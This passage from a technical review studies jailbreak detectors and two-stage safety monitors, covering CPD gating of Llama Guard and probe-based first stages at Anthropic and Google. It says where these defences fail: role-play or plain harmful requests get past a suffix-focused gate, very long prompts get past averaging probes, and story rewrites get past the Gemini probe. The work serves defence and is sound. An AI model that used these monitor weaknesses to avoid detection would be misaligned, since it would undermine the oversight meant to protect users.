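A developer could set stricter thresholds and accept more missed attacks. How many more depends on the detector, and AUROC doesn't settle it. Consider two invented detectors:

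- Detector A scores 80% of attacks above every benign prompt. It can't tell the other 20% of attacks from benign prompts.
- Detector B scores 80% of benign prompts below every attack. It can't tell the other 20% of benign prompts from attacks.

Detectors A and B both have an AUROC of 0.90. Detector A catches 800 of the 1,000 attacks without flagging any benign prompts, while detector B flags 15,840 benign prompts to catch the same number. Detector A could work alone, but detector B would refuse about one user in six. A developer therefore needs to know the true positive rate at a false positive rate the service can tolerate, such as 0.1%.

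Detector B could still be useful as a first filter. If a flag only triggers a second check, the detector in the opening example reduces the number of second checks from 100,000 to 5,850. However, the 100 attacks it misses never reach the second check.

### Using CPD to decide when to call Llama Guard

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this arrangement on 17,297 prompts, of which 724 (4.2%) were attacks with optimised suffixes. CPD scores every prompt, and Llama Guard examines only those above a gate threshold. The system treats the rest as benign.

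At the threshold with the best F1, CPD reduced calls to the first version of Llama Guard by 22% and calls to the second by 17%. A nearby threshold gave the same F1 to two decimals and saved far more:

| | Version 1 alone | Version 1 with CPD | Version 2 alone | Version 2 with CPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls saved | – | 42.2% | – | 33.8% |
| Recall | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Precision | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
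| F1 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

With version 1, each call took 0.55 seconds, so skipping 7,301 calls would save about 67 minutes out of 159 if the calls ran one after another. But the system misses roughly 20 attacks that Llama Guard would have caught. This loss doesn't show in the F1 score because the gate also removes some of Llama Guard's false alarms. Recall cannot rise, because an attack now has to trigger both detectors to be caught.

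The savings are modest for a stream that is almost 96% benign. At the 42% setting, CPD sends 9,996 prompts to Llama Guard. At most 724 of these are attacks, so CPD sends on at least 56% of the benign prompts. A stricter gate would save more calls but miss more attacks. One that sent on 84% of attacks and 18% of benign prompts, CPD's rates in a separate test, would save 79% of the calls. If the two detectors' mistakes were independent, recall with version 1 would fall from 0.85 to about 0.71.

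The benign prompts were deliberately difficult, with a target perplexity three times that of the attacks, so CPD might save more calls on ordinary traffic. This also put the competing perplexity-based gates at a disadvantage. The best of them saved 18% of calls to version 1 and 14% to version 2.

A bigger concern is that every attack in the stream had a suffix. CPD isn't designed to catch role-play or plain harmful requests, so using it as a gate could keep them from reaching Llama Guard. The experiment doesn't measure how many attacks would be missed this way. A developer who wants protection against such prompts would need another way to send them to Llama Guard, such as a topic filter or checks on a random sample of the prompts that CPD clears.

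### First-stage monitors at AI companies

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both described two-stage monitoring for their commercial models. Their first stages use probes on hidden states, not token uncertainty.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal values, monitors every exchange as the model writes. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the final score combines the outputs of both.

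The system ran on real traffic for a month in a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second check, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Per 100,000 exchanges, that is about 5,500 second checks and 50 refusals. Used alone at the same threshold, the probe would have refused all 5,500.

The first stage has to use very little computation because it runs on all traffic. In an earlier version, it was a small language model that needed a third as much computation as the second-stage classifier. The second stage examined only about 10% of traffic, so the first stage accounted for 77% of the total computation. Using a probe instead nearly eliminates the first stage's share. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27B model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4B classifier.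 The final system needs about a fortieth as much computation as a single classifier that reads every exchange.

It also faced a harder test than the uncertainty detectors have. People spent about 1,700 hours trying to break it and found one serious vulnerability but no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies probes for detecting cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its findings informed probes that Google has deployed. In its two-stage design, the probe classifies clear cases and sends uncertain ones to a language model. This gave a lower error than running Gemini 2.5 Flash on every prompt, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide.

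Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by weighting the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, because attacks are very rare.

Probes also miss some attacks. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, while the design the researchers selected missed 3%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a detector, missed 21%.

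OpenAI has described a different kind of first stage. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier determines whether content concerns biology, and a second check, which takes more compute, runs only if it does.

These systems weaken the argument for using token uncertainty as a first filter to save computation, though it could work well in that role. A company that runs its own model can read hidden states with little more computation than token probabilities require, and it can train a probe on them to recognise the harmful content it cares about. Uncertainty methods still have an advantage when a developer lacks the labelled data to train a probe.

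Token uncertainty might also improve a probe. Anthropic's probe and its external classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than either alone. Combining CPD's score with a probe's would show whether uncertainty adds information the probe lacks.

### Who can read the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model can read all its token probabilities, as can a company that runs its own closed model. A developer who builds on a commercial interface gets only what the provider returns, and user reports suggest that this varies:

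- In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user gives a working request for the 20 most probable tokens at each position of an answer from GPT-4.1 nano.
- For the GPT-5 series, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message stating that reasoning models don't support log probabilities.
- A developer in *GPT-5.1/5.2* did obtain them from those two models with reasoning turned off, but received an empty list when requesting output in a fixed format.
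- On Google's forum, *Get logprobs at output token level* describes a similar refusal from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

These accounts come from users, not official documentation, and providers may have changed their interfaces since. They still show that a detector can stop working because a customer switches models or asks for a different output format.

Some methods need only partial access to the model's token probabilities. FJD needs them for only the first token of the answer, and SPD can work with the top five at each position. CPD needs the full distribution at every token of the prompt, so a list of likely answer tokens doesn't help. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest estimating uncertainty by sampling repeatedly, but that would lose much of the saving in computation.

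Even with access to token probabilities, an operator may need to recalibrate CPD's threshold after editing the system prompt, because CPD measures entropy in units taken from that prompt. Suppose a new system prompt leaves the baseline unchanged but halves the scale from 0.8 to 0.4. With zero slack, every running total doubles. A harmless prompt that used to reach 25 would now reach 50 and trigger a false alarm at the illustrative threshold of 43.9.

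Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend recalibrating periodically on benign prompts that resemble current traffic. FJD has a similar problem with model updates. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not give consistently strong results because model versions respond differently to the instruction it adds.

### Newer models and long reasoning

Most tests of these detectors used models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Exceptions include SPD's tests on GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, and Nikolenko and colleagues' work on Qwen3 8B. But the main experiments on FJD, SPD, CPD and LightDefense all used models that answer without a long chain of thought, so the measured error rates may not carry over to reasoning models.

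A first-token detector could read the start of the reasoning or the start of the final answer. The start of the reasoning may be a stock phrase that reveals little about the request, as SENTRY's near-identical jailbreak scores on the distilled DeepSeek model suggest. The start of the answer may be more informative, but it comes late. If a model writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, it has done about 95% of the computation before the answer begins. The detector could still block a harmful answer, but it would save little computation, and the model would already have written any harmful details in its reasoning.

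CPD avoids this difficulty because it finishes before the reasoning starts. But it is more likely to raise an alarm by chance on long inputs, and the long prompts in the Gemini experiments averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

A fast filter that decides when to run Llama Guard is also less useful when the model reasons at length. At 100 tokens per second, the 9,500 tokens in this example take 95 seconds. A half-second Llama Guard check on the prompt adds less than 1% to that, and skipping 42% of those checks would save only about 0.2% of the total time, so a developer may prefer to run the check every time. Methods that generate several complete answers need much more computation on such a model.
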